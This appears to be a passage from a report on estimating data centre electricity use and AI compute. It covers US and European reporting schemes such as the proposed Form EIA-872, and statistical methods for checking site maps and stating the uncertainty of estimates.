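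The LBNL estimates give some support to the lower figure. Smith and colleagues expect annual use to grow by about 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which is what 65 GW of new load would use at a load factor of 80%. Utilities assume new load will have a load factor of 96%, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'*. At that load factor, 90 GW would use 757 TWh a year, more than LBNL's central estimate for all US data centres in 2030.

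London Economics International's *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion, that forecasts for 77% of the US power market would together require 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, even with optimistic growth in manufacturing. If the rest of the country grew in proportion, the United States would need 117% of the world's chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which has raised concerns about data centres' environmental effects, commissioned the work, according to the American Public Power Association. The assumptions about chips, which date from mid-2025, are therefore worth checking, but a small correction would not remove the shortfall.

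The Southern Environmental Law Center also promotes a Monte Carlo study of utilities in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas. Its *Experts say utilities’ projected data center growth is speculative* (2026) puts the chance of the growth they are planning for at roughly 0.2%. The finding that this growth is unlikely is more credible than the exact figure, because a probability so small depends on the extreme ends of the ranges the modellers chose, and modest changes to them could raise it several times over.

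Some recent evidence points to higher demand. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives scenarios for 2030 that are 60% higher than its previous ones, with data centres using 9% to 17% of US electricity. EPRI drew on sites in operation and under construction as well as announced plans. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* that the data centre figure was too high, but he still expects total peak demand to grow by about 140 GW.

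There is less evidence from Britain. City AM's opinion article *Britain’s data centres are eating the grid* reports that, according to the energy regulator, Ofgem, 20 GW of data centre projects have achieved financial commitment. This is stronger evidence that a project will be built than a completed form, although a developer can still cancel. At a load factor of 0.58, those projects would use about 102 TWh a year. The article says the government's latest projection is for data centres to emit at least 34 million tonnes over the decade to 2035, and that building the full 20 GW could raise this to 70 million. CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026), a submission to a British inquiry, gives about 12 million tonnes a year by 2035, or 37 million a year if demand is high and the grid is dirtier.

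### Why planners use high figures

Planners know that the queues are inflated but often cannot tell which requests are real. ERCOT built its process for 40 to 50 large projects at a time, but it received 225 new requests in 2025. Any discount it applied without examining them would have been a guess, and too large a discount could leave the grid short of power. A shortage can cause blackouts, while the cost of excess capacity is spread over many customers and years.

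Planners also have some reason to distrust low forecasts. LBNL's 2016 projection missed the rise of AI, and EPRI has just had to raise its scenarios sharply. But Koomey reminds regulators in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* that analysts have overestimated the electricity use of computers for decades.

Critics suspect that utilities have a financial motive to overstate demand. According to a paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency group, utilities are guaranteed to recover the cost of new capacity, and customers often bear the risk of overbuilding. The executive writing in POWER disagrees in part, pointing out that a utility cannot recover spending that its regulator later finds unjustified. Both can be true, since a utility faces much less risk from overbuilding once its forecast is approved. Utilities do lower their figures when they have better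 information, as Exelon and AEP Ohio did.

High forecasts, even as a precaution, raise prices before anyone builds the data centres. The cost of PJM's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in future years, rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $16.4 billion for 2027–28. The executive attributes this mainly to data centre forecasts.

Utilities and states are therefore trying to make developers commit earlier. Ohio requires new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the energy they say they will use, and Virginia ties large customers to 14-year contracts. A new Texas law imposes a $100,000 fee and requires developers to disclose duplicate requests. ERCOT plans to study projects in batches, starting with those that already have land and financing. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that public opposition, changing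 state policies and the way utilities earn their profits are complicating such efforts.

Borenstein argues that even if better screening left only the real projects, suppliers could not deliver enough equipment to serve them in the near term. If he is right, the amount of new load that connects by 2030 will depend more on equipment deliveries than on the length of any queue.

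## Meters, surveys and mandatory reports, 2024 to December 2026

Governments can avoid much of this inference by asking operators and utilities for their figures. US law has allowed this since the energy shortages of the 1970s, when Congress gave federal officials the power to demand information from energy suppliers and major consumers. In 1976 Congress set up the office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA). ARI notes that the concern has since shifted from restricted supply to growing demand and an unstable grid. But EIA ran no regular survey of data centres, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still quoting LBNL's modelled total for 2023.

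### The cryptocurrency survey of 2024

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with cryptocurrency mines, data centres whose computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. In early 2024 it estimated that they used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a range too wide to be much use to grid planners. In January, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal surveys, gave EIA emergency clearance to start a compulsory survey of known miners without first asking for public comment.

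EIA requested comment afterwards, in *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024), a notice of 9 February. The agency asked whether the information would have practical use and whether its estimate of the burden on respondents was accurate. On 22 February Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the answers would expose commercially sensitive information.

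A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day. On 1 March EIA settled, agreeing to destroy the answers it had already received and to take public comments before trying again. The case ended before any court decided whether EIA may require such data from miners, so it mainly affected procedure. EIA's later work on data centres has been much slower and more careful.

### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

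On 25 March 2026 EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot studies in three areas: Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that operate data centres there. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and DC. Each company was asked to report on at least one data centre in its area, which is enough to test the questions but not to calculate a state's total data centre electricity use. Companies could also have chosen to report on their best-run sites.

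On the same day, Senator Warren's office published a letter urging EIA to make an annual survey mandatory. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April. EIA (2026) planned to finish a second round of pilots, in at least three more states, by 30 September, and then to run a mandatory survey after public comment. The pilots ask about annual electricity consumption, floor area, cooling, servers, PUE and on-site generation, though each respondent gets only some of the questions. Abbey added that the pilot results would not count as official statistics.

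EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Form EIA-872 would go to every US data centre with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, according to Voltgrid News. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, a 60-day period that EIA skipped in 2024.

According to Voltgrid News, EIA's notice did not specify whether answering would be compulsory. Abbey's letter suggests it will be, but the form still needs OMB's approval. By late November, EIA had not published the list of questions or any results from the pilots.

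The 1 MW threshold should have little effect on a national total. The Harvard-led team's 2024 preprint listed 2,132 data centres of all types and put its coverage at 78%, which implies about 2,700 in the country. If the 1,300 that EIA would leave out averaged 0.5 MW of IT power, with a PUE of 1.4 and a load factor of 60%, they would use about 5 TWh a year, less than 3% of LBNL's estimate for 2024. Server rooms in ordinary offices would add some to the omitted electricity use, since few of them appear on any list.

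EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026, which would produce the first measured national total. That total would be the first direct test of the LBNL model, nearly two decades after the 2007 report to Congress.

### Asking the utilities

Utilities meter their customers, so they could report data centres' electricity use without the operators' help. EIA collects annual sales figures on Form 861 from about 1,735 larger power companies, but the form has no separate category for data centres.

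The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a new US law on energy permits and electricity costs, would require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centres separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in Edwards (2026), *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The act requires EIA to revise Form 861 for this purpose, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the legal publisher JD Supra. The Senate passed the act by 62 votes to 33 in November. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

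The results will depend on which customers count as data centres. The version of the bill released in September defined data centres as customers, or groups of customers at one place, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). It included cryptocurrency mines but not computers that merely support a factory or office. The act's other sections define data centres differently, so a site can fall under one section and not another.

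If the final act kept that definition, the new figures will not match LBNL's 176 TWh, which excludes cryptocurrency mining. LBNL's total was 4.4% of US electricity, and EIA estimates that mining uses 0.6% to 2.3%, so including mining would raise the total by 14% to 52%. Readers who compare the two figures without adjusting for mining could mistake the difference for AI growth.

Regulators are also building lists of large loads. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, to write rules for data centres by the end of the year. The rules must require operators of "computational loads" to register, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). FERC acted because NERC had documented several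 grid disturbances that such loads caused or worsened.

商傳媒 reports that FERC has also approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register, apparently for the PJM grid region. That threshold is high for a census, since the average site in the Harvard-led catalogue of hyperscale data centres has a capacity of only 39.9 MW. The register would be most useful for confirming that a large site exists and which utility serves it.

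Pennsylvania has gone further than the federal government by requiring data centres to report their energy use to the state every year, under a July 2026 law described in *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law* (DiGangi, 2026). The law also requires PJM to give state regulators more insight into its demand forecasts, which could help them find duplicate requests.

### Europe's reports and Ireland's meters

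The European Union made reporting compulsory earlier. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half EIA's proposed threshold, and exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. A regulation adopted in 2024 requires operators to report annually to a European database on installed IT power, floor area, total and IT energy use, water use, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic, but not on the number of AI chips.

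The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025. The first round was far from complete, so its total would understate the electricity use of the EU's data centres. The Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the whole Union. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, except for trade secrets.

Germany applies a lower threshold of 300 kW, measured by the site's electrical connection instead of its IT power. A German data centre with a 450 kW connection therefore has to report to the German authorities but not to the EU.

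Schemes can thus cover quite different sets of sites even where their thresholds look alike.

| Scheme | Who reports | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's register | Operators | 300 kW of electrical connection |
| EU database | Operators | 500 kW of installed IT power |
| Form EIA-872, proposed | Operators | 1 MW of IT design capacity |
| Large-load register, United States | Utilities | 50 MW of load |
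| Bill for reports to the US environment agency | Operators of AI data centres | More than 50 MW of peak load or rated capacity |

A data centre with 45 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 has 54 MW of facility power. It falls below a 50 MW threshold for IT power but above a 50 MW threshold for load on the grid.

Ireland has the best-known national figures based on meters. Its Central Statistics Office publishes how much electricity the country's networks deliver to data centres, without surveying the operators. Data centres' share of all metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021 and 22% in 2024, when they used about 7 TWh. In 2023 their consumption overtook that of all the country's urban homes combined.

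The nearly flat global energy use that Masanet and colleagues found up to 2018 is compatible with very fast growth in Ireland, a small country where several American companies were building data centres. A worldwide model could not have shown that growth, so it was of little use to a national grid planner.

Even meter readings make poor forecasts by themselves. Irish data centres used 20% more electricity in 2023 than in 2022, but growth slowed to 10% in 2024. Extrapolating the 20% growth would have given a forecast of 7.6 TWh for 2024, about 9% too high.

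Britain's longest-running reports of data centre energy use come from a voluntary scheme, the Climate Change Agreements. Since 2014, companies that rent out data centre space have been able to report their energy use and accept efficiency targets in return for a discount on an energy tax. The scheme doesn't cover buildings that cloud companies run for their own computers, so its reports cannot give a national total.

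### How reported figures go wrong

Missing answers can cause a large error even when the response rate is high. Suppose a survey covered Epoch AI's 96 sites, with 15.1 GW of IT power, and received answers for all but the five largest. The response rate would be 95%, but the survey would have captured only 11.2 GW. Scaling this up by the number of missing sites would give 11.8 GW, still 22% too low. The usual remedy is to scale by capacity, which requires an outside estimate of the missing sites' capacity. Satellite maps and permits could supply that, so indirect methods will still be useful alongside surveys.

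Site boundaries are another source of error. EIA's pilots define a data centre as a dedicated building, or a distinct part of one, together with its power, cooling and network equipment. Form EIA-872 would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒. If a server hall in an office block shares its cooling with the offices, someone has to decide how much of the chillers' electricity belongs to the hall. Where one company owns a building and others rent space in it, each may assume that another is filing the form.

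Two operators can measure PUE at different points and both follow the international standard, which allows three. For example, a site might use 120 GWh in a year, of which 100 GWh leaves its backup power units and 97 GWh reaches the servers. Its PUE is 1.20 if measured at the backup units and 1.24 if measured at the servers. An official checking returns can reject a PUE below 1, which is impossible, but cannot tell when one operator's 1.20 and another's 1.24 describe the same efficiency.

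On-site generation matters most for Form 861, because it is not a utility sale. The 15 to 27 GW that the IEA expects by 2030 would supply about 92 to 166 TWh a year at a load factor of 70%. If all of it were in the United States, that would be 14% to 26% of LBNL's central estimate for the country's data centres. EIA could detect on-site generation by comparing the two forms, provided that EIA-872 asks operators for total consumption as well as purchases. A large gap between the operators' and utilities' totals would indicate on-site power or a mistake in one of the totals.

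EIA would publish EIA-872 results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. The agency routinely withholds totals that would reveal one company's figures, so it could withhold those for states where one or two operators dominate. Researchers can test LBNL's model against a national total, but Epoch AI would have no individual meter readings to compare with its estimates for Abilene or Horinger.

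Electricity meters also do not record chips or what they are doing. Epoch AI projects a tenfold difference in compute between Google's first and fifth buildings at Omaha, yet their electricity bills could be almost identical. EIA's pilots included questions on servers, and if the national form keeps them, it could provide some information about chips, at least for the country as a whole.

### What operators object to

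The Texas audit shows that operators treat disclosure to a regulator very differently from disclosure to the public. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data centre connections to the state's grid pending an audit. The research firm BNEF estimated that the delay could affect 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). Developers therefore had a strong reason to cooperate, and by early December 95% of the projects had answered a survey of more than 250 questions (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026).

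ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. Only six had indicated they were open to this. ERCOT's Chad Seely thought concern about exact locations might explain some of the reluctance, and the operator will now ask only for the county. It refused to let companies choose which other answers to release, but disclosure remains optional and the state will not name the projects that decline.

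The objection about location has some merit for a project that has not yet bought all its land, since publicity could raise the price or attract opponents. It is much weaker for a finished site, because anyone nearby can see the building and researchers have already mapped many of the large sites from public sources.

Operators have a better case for keeping electricity use secret. A competitor who knew a building's annual consumption, its capacity and roughly which chips it held could work out how busy those chips were. Publishing only totals avoids this problem but leaves outsiders unable to check any single site. Releasing site figures after two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, because many of the chips would be out of date by then.

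Cost is a weak objection to EIA's survey. EIA estimates that an average response would take 8.7 hours and cost about $830. A data centre drawing 1 MW all year would spend about $700,000 on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and most respondents would be far larger. The Texas audit was much more expensive, but BNEF's $15 billion figure comes from halting connections, which a survey does not require.

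Some members of Congress want the data published. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes a proposal by Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, for EIA to collect and publish data on each centre's ownership, energy use and water use. Companies that failed to report or misled the agency could be fined up to $1 million a day. Another bill would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental effects every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The bill's 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

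The second bill's exception could undo much of its purpose, since operators tend to regard their electricity use as confidential. Vindman's bill would produce better data for checking indirect estimates, but its fines for an incomplete form, which can reach $365 million a year, would probably prompt another lawsuit like the one the miners brought in 2024.

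## Checking a map against ground truth

Epoch AI could check its cooling model only where someone had published a suitable figure. A government office can choose the test sites itself, send inspectors and ask utilities for meter readings. It should check the list of sites before the capacity figures, because even a precise capacity estimate is useless if the building is actually a warehouse.

The office should start by saving a dated copy of the map, so that later corrections don't count as successes. It should also write down what counts as a site, for example a campus with at least 10 MW of IT power that was running on 1 January. It needs separate evidence that a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes Vineland, a data centre campus with two 50 MW buildings reported as "operational". Drone images from 9 March 2026 showed that one building looked finished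 but was producing no heat, and that the other was still a steel frame. A map based on the reported status would have shown 100 MW of running capacity where there was none. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but a steel frame is easy to identify in drone images.

### Searching a random sample of land

To measure how many real sites are on the map, the office needs a set that the mapmakers did not help to choose. It can divide the country into squares, pick some at random and search each one fully, using aerial images, building permits, utility records and, where doubts remain, a visit. Most squares contain no data centres, so it makes sense to search a larger share of the squares near big substations and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

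Suppose a country has 1,000 squares of 100 km² each.

| Land | Squares | Searched | Real sites found | Of these, on the map | Real sites, scaled up | On the map, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near big substations | 100 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Everywhere else | 900 | 90 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Whole country | 1,000 | 140 | 45 | 31 | 130 | 70 |

The office searched half the squares near substations, so each site it found there counts as two. Elsewhere it searched a tenth, so each site counts as ten. With these weights, the map's detection rate, the share of real sites it includes, is 70 ÷ 130, or 54%. Dividing the raw counts, 31 by 45, would give 69%, which is too high because the office searched hardest where the map was most complete.

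The 54% figure depends heavily on a few finds. One more unlisted site in the ordinary squares would add ten to the national total and lower the detection rate to 50%. Searching more of those squares would help, but high-resolution satellite images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 140 squares cover 14,000 km², so the images would cost about $210,000 at the lowest price. Free ten-metre images can rule out open farmland first. Data centres also cluster, so a hundred real sites from two crowded squares in Northern Virginia would be much weaker evidence than a hundred from fifty squares.

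The false-listing rate, the share of listed sites that are not real, is easier to measure. The office draws perhaps 50 entries at random from the map and checks each one. If six turn out to be warehouses, cancelled projects or duplicates, the rate is 12%.

Some entries will stay unresolved, especially when the question is whether a site is used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which lists 9,946 data centres worldwide, found specific enough public evidence of AI use for only 181 of 451 candidates and left the other 270 unresolved instead of calling them non-AI. An office that checked a list of 451 supposed AI sites and got the same result could say only that the false-listing rate was between 0% and 60%. It should publish both figures, because dropping the unresolved entries would give a rate of 0%.

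The office should also calculate the detection rate by capacity, which is what researchers in this field usually mean by coverage. If the 70 listed sites in the example average 100 MW and the 60 missing ones average 20 MW, the map includes 54% of the sites but 85% of the capacity. That might be good enough for a grid planner, but not for an inspector looking for undeclared sites.

Checking only famous sites avoids this work but makes the map look more accurate than it is. Mapmakers find many sites by reading the news, so a test list drawn from the news will match the map almost automatically. In the example, an office that looked up 20 well-known campuses might find all of them on a map that misses nearly half the country's sites. Capacity estimates are also unusually good for famous sites. Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, whereas an unannounced 30 MW building may have one blurry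 image and no disclosures.

### Searching with software

The full search could be cheaper if software could recognise data centres in free satellite images. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven pretrained image models could sort 18,756 satellite tiles into 13 types of infrastructure, such as airports, solar farms and data centres. Each tile was 600 m across, with ten-metre pixels.

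Their score is F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of the software's labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The best model scored 0.776 on data centres. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it would find about 78 of every 100 data centres, and about 22 of every 100 tiles it labelled as data centres would be something else. A small network trained from scratch scored 0.518. The best model, which had learned from 1.7 billion ordinary web images, also beat models built specifically for satellite images.

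This result is promising for ten-metre images, but it does not measure how well software would search a country. Every tile was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, so the models were never tested on forests, housing estates or, most importantly, warehouses. Virginia covers about 110,000 km², or some 305,000 tiles. Software that found 78% of the 142 hyperscale data centres the Harvard-led team catalogued there would find about 111. If it also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other tiles, it would add about 305 false sites, and only about a quarter of the sites it flagged would be real.

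A person could check those 416 tiles against sharper images in a few days, so even this performance would save a lot of work. But nobody would look again at the tiles containing the 31 sites the software missed, so the office should still search a random sample of the rejected tiles by hand.

The benchmark's labels have problems too. They come from OpenStreetMap, where volunteers tag buildings, and Guthrie and colleagues checked only a sample of power sites in Maine and New Hampshire by hand. Volunteers are probably more likely to tag a well-known data centre than an obscure one, which would give the benchmark its own version of the famous-site problem.

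### Estimating what two lists missed

An office that cannot afford a large land search can get a rough count of missing sites from two existing lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has 120 sites, another has 80, and 60 sites are on both. The first list includes 60 of the second list's 80 sites, or 75%. If it also includes 75% of all the sites in the country, the total is

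120 ÷ 0.75 = 120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160

The lists name 140 different sites between them, so about 20 sites are on neither.

The calculation assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the second. Large sites break this assumption because they attract news coverage, need more permits and appear in utility filings, so tend to be on both lists. The following country has 240 sites and would produce the same two lists.

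| Sites | Real number | On the first list | On the second list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 72 | 60 | 54 | 2 |
| Small | 160 | 48 | 20 | 6 | 98 |
| All | 240 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 100 |

Here the simple estimate of 160 is a third too low, and nearly all the sites on neither list are small. Estimating large and small sites separately gives the correct figures of 80 large sites and 160 small ones. But the figure for small sites is uncertain because it depends on an overlap of just six. With eight shared sites it would be 120, and with four it would be 240.

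Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. The permit for Google's Omaha site is in the name of Westwood Solutions, so a clerk comparing names could easily count it as two sites. If that happened to 10 of the 60 shared sites, the overlap would fall to 50 and the estimated total would rise to 192. False entries also inflate the total, so the office should remove them from both lists before comparing them. It should also avoid pairing lists that cover different regions, since the small overlap would falsely suggest that many sites are missing.

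Most public lists of data centres are far from independent of one another. The Federation of American Scientists notes that directories such as Baxtel, Data Center Map and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's atlas draw on permits, news articles and other open sources. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* used commercial directories to find sites and to cross-check them, so comparing its inventory with one of those directories would show a large overlap and give too low an estimate of the total. A utility's list of large customers and a list made purely from satellite images would be a better pair to compare. Both would still tend to miss small server halls in office buildings, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

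### Testing the capacity figures

For each test site, the office needs a trusted value for the same quantity the map gives. A count of installed servers can check the map's figure for IT power. A utility meter can check its figure for facility power, but only if the site is nearly full, because the highest reading at a half-empty building will be far below its capacity. The office should test all the largest sites, since they account for much of the total power, and a random sample of the rest.

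Test sites must be separate from those the mapmakers used to build or adjust their model. A simple rule is that mapmakers submit their estimates before they see the trusted values. EIA's confidentiality rules would probably keep individual meter readings from researchers, but the agency's staff might still be able to run the comparison and publish only the overall errors.

Holding back whole regions gives a fairer test of how a model will do somewhere new than holding back random sites, because neighbouring sites are often near-copies. Google's data centres at Omaha and nearby Papillion have the same estimated power, so either one is an easy test for a model that has already used the other. Holding back all of one company's sites is also useful, since companies reuse designs across regions.

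Guthrie and colleagues followed this principle by dividing the world into blocks 200 km across and keeping every tile in a block together. They report that 46.5% of tiles ended up in a different group than under a random split, and take this as a sign that nearby tiles are alike. It is no such sign. They put 70% of the data in one group and 15% in each of two others, and any two unrelated splits in those proportions disagree on 46.5% of tiles:

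1 − (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.465

The blocks are still a good idea, but only comparing the models' scores under the two splits would show how much they matter.

A model's average error can be small nationally even when its errors in one region are large. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, the Harvard-led team's preprint, breaks down one test of its model for predicting capacity from floor area. The predictions were too high by an average of 1.3 MW over the whole test, but by 11.7 MW at the five sites on the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the Pacific Northwest. The average size of the errors at those five sites was also 11.7 MW, so all five predictions were too high. Five sites are too few to prove a regional bias, but the possibility matters for planning in that region.

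Summary scores such as R² can mislead. R² depends on how much the test sites differ in size as well as on the errors. In the team's tests, R² was better for whole grid regions than for random sites, even though the average error was larger for the regions. The median and spread of the ratios of estimated to true values are more informative.

Suppose we divide each estimate by the true value at nine test sites and get ratios of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.10, 1.30 and 1.90. The median is 0.90, so the typical estimate is 10% too low. The average is an almost perfect 1.01, but only because one estimate was nearly double the true value. Seven of the nine ratios are from 0.70 to 1.30. A planner can use that range to decide how many megawatts to allow for, but can't do that with an R².

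### What a good regional total can hide

Solar panels have provided a fuller test of mapping from overhead images than data centres have, because there are many more of them and they can be compared with official records. In *Mapping solar array location, size, and capacity using deep learning*, Malof, Li and colleagues (2019) trained software to outline solar panels in aerial and satellite images. Their training data covered more than 400 km² of three Californian cities and included 16,000 hand-labelled installations.

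In California, the software found 77% of the real installations, and 76% of its detections were correct. The number of sites on a list, compared with the real number, is the detection rate divided by the precision:

0.77 ÷ 0.76 = 1.01

A city with 100 solar installations would therefore get a count of 101, but 23 real installations would be missing and 24 of the listed ones would be false. These errors would nearly cancel, so comparing totals would not reveal them.

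Malof and colleagues then mapped the whole of Connecticut, after adapting the software with hand labels for 0.1% of the state's area. They checked two towns fully by eye and counted any overlap with a real panel as a success, a looser standard than in California. The software found 75% of the installations in Durham with 91% precision, and 88% in Trumbull with 86% precision. By the same formula, the count would be 18% too low in Durham and 2% too high in Trumbull. Missed installations and false detections cancelled out in the Californian total, but they do not cancel equally well everywhere, even within one small state.

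They estimated capacity by multiplying each installation's area by a constant, which they set using one town's official total. They then added up the estimates for each of the state's 168 municipalities and compared the totals with official records. The correlation was 0.88, or 0.91 when they used the panels' colour to adjust the constant for each installation. They left out one municipality, Groton, as an outlier with a known cause, after finding that the software had mapped its panels accurately.

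These results are good evidence of which towns have a lot of solar power, but much weaker evidence about any one roof. The correlation would be the same if every estimate doubled, or if the method missed real panels and detected false ones of the same size on neighbouring roofs. Towns with more buildings also tend to have more panels, which helps almost any reasonable method rank them correctly. The Connecticut test did not compare capacity for individual installations, although Malof and colleagues cite earlier work that did so successfully with different software.

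Regional totals would be even less reliable for data centres than for solar installations. A town may have hundreds of solar installations, so many of the errors can cancel out, but a county may have only three data centres, and one mistake like the 1.5 GW estimate for Fairwater would outweigh the other errors. An official deciding whether to inspect a particular building needs to know how large the errors are at individual sites, even if the totals look accurate.

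### Comparing regional sums with meters

Regional totals are still worth checking because they reveal bias that a small test sample could miss. Ireland is a good place to do this because its statistics office publishes data centres' metered electricity use. The office uses a load factor to convert the map's facility power for a region into annual electricity use, then compares the result with the metered use.

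The comparison tests the capacity and the load factor together, so two errors can cancel. If a region's true capacity is 1,000 MW and its load factor is 70%, its data centres use 6.1 TWh a year. A map that shows 1,400 MW, with an assumed load factor of 50%, gives the same total. To avoid this, the office should take the load factor from metered sites before it looks at the regional total, and not adjust it afterwards. It also needs to add any electricity that sites generate themselves to the regional total.

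Without a metered total, researchers cannot easily settle even large disagreements. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) estimates that US hyperscale data centres draw 4.5 to 5.0 GW, or roughly 40 to 45 TWh a year, while the Harvard-led team estimates 68 to 99 TWh for only 403 sites. The lower estimate comes from grouping known data centres into hexagonal areas and adding up the demand in the 40 areas that the researchers classified as hyperscale. They report that it stays stable when they change the size of the hexagons, but this does not show that the total is right. They also describe it as a conservative lower bound, but it is not a strict minimum. Missing sites lower the estimate, but the researchers also assumed the highest sustained demand for each area, which raises it.

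### When two estimates share an input

Two estimates can agree and both be wrong if they use the same faulty input. Suppose a company announces that a site will hold 50,000 chips but installs only 35,000. One analyst multiplies the announced number by 2.1 kW of IT power per chip and gets 105 MW. Another uses a newspaper's figure of 100 MW, which a reporter worked out from the same announcement. The estimates differ by only 5%, but both are about 40% too high, because the installed chips account for only 73.5 MW.

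The office can guard against this by tracing each estimate to its original observations, such as an image, a meter reading or a company statement, and counting those instead of the estimates. It can also raise a suspect input by 10% and recalculate. If both estimates rise by 10%, their agreement is no evidence that the input is correct. A flexible assumption can also produce agreement, as the 20% utilisation rate did for the two ChinaTalk estimates of China's compute.

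Hold-out tests have the same weakness when the test values come from the same place as the training values. The Harvard-led team trained and tested its model on Baxtel's capacity figures, so the test measures only how well the model reproduces those figures. If many of them were IT power instead of facility power, the model would have learned the mistake and still passed the test. Comparing a few dozen of Baxtel's figures with utility records would reveal such a mistake, no matter how the team had split the data.

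## Stating the uncertainty of an estimate

An office that has tested its map has a good idea of how wrong the figures might be, but someone who reads one of those figures in a news story will know this only if the office published the uncertainty beside it and the reporter included it.

### What to print beside a figure

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger is a useful example to follow, because Epoch AI has published almost everything a reader would need to judge it.

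| What the reader needs | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | 81,000 H100e, the peak 8-bit speed of the chips in working buildings |
| Date of the evidence | Satellite images up to August 2026, estimate revised on 6 November |
| Coverage | Three buildings, leaving out the North zone and a fourth building not yet running |
| Interval and its probability | 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, 90% |
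| Observed | Cooling towers, vapour and turning fans |
| Assumed | 76% of the racks are full, and nearly all the chips are Ascend 910Cs |
| Known biases and their direction | About 24% too low if the racks are full, too low if the North zone holds AI servers, too high if the chips are older |
| Change since the last estimate | Down from 89,000 H100e |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's public log of revisions. Intelligence analysts also have to explain how a judgement differs from what they published before. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires this, and PHIA (2025), the British government's office for standards in intelligence assessment, has a similar rule.

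An estimate needs to specify exactly which quantity it refers to. Epoch AI estimates that companies have bought about 20 million H100e but are operating only about 16 million, so "How much AI compute exists?" has at least two correct answers. Power capacity is also easy to confuse with power consumption. Epoch AI itself describes Amazon's New Carlisle site as "drawing" 1,037 MW, which is its capacity. If the site ran at the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, it would draw 620 to 830 MW on average.

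The date of an estimate matters because estimates can change a great deal in a few months. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Alibaba's site at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. It now lists 32,000, probably because it changed its assumption about the chips. Epoch AI had expected 80% of its compute estimates for sites like this one to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, but this one changed by a factor of four. The June data also contain a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so anyone who added up the column would have counted Omaha twice.

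The publisher should also round the estimate. In Epoch AI's sales data, the estimate for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022 is 147,645 chips, with a 90% range of 113,423 to 191,482 (Epoch AI marks the quarter as incomplete). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns readers not to treat unrounded figures as precise, and explains that they give slightly more accurate sums. That is a good reason to keep the digits in the data file, but a press release should say "about 150,000".

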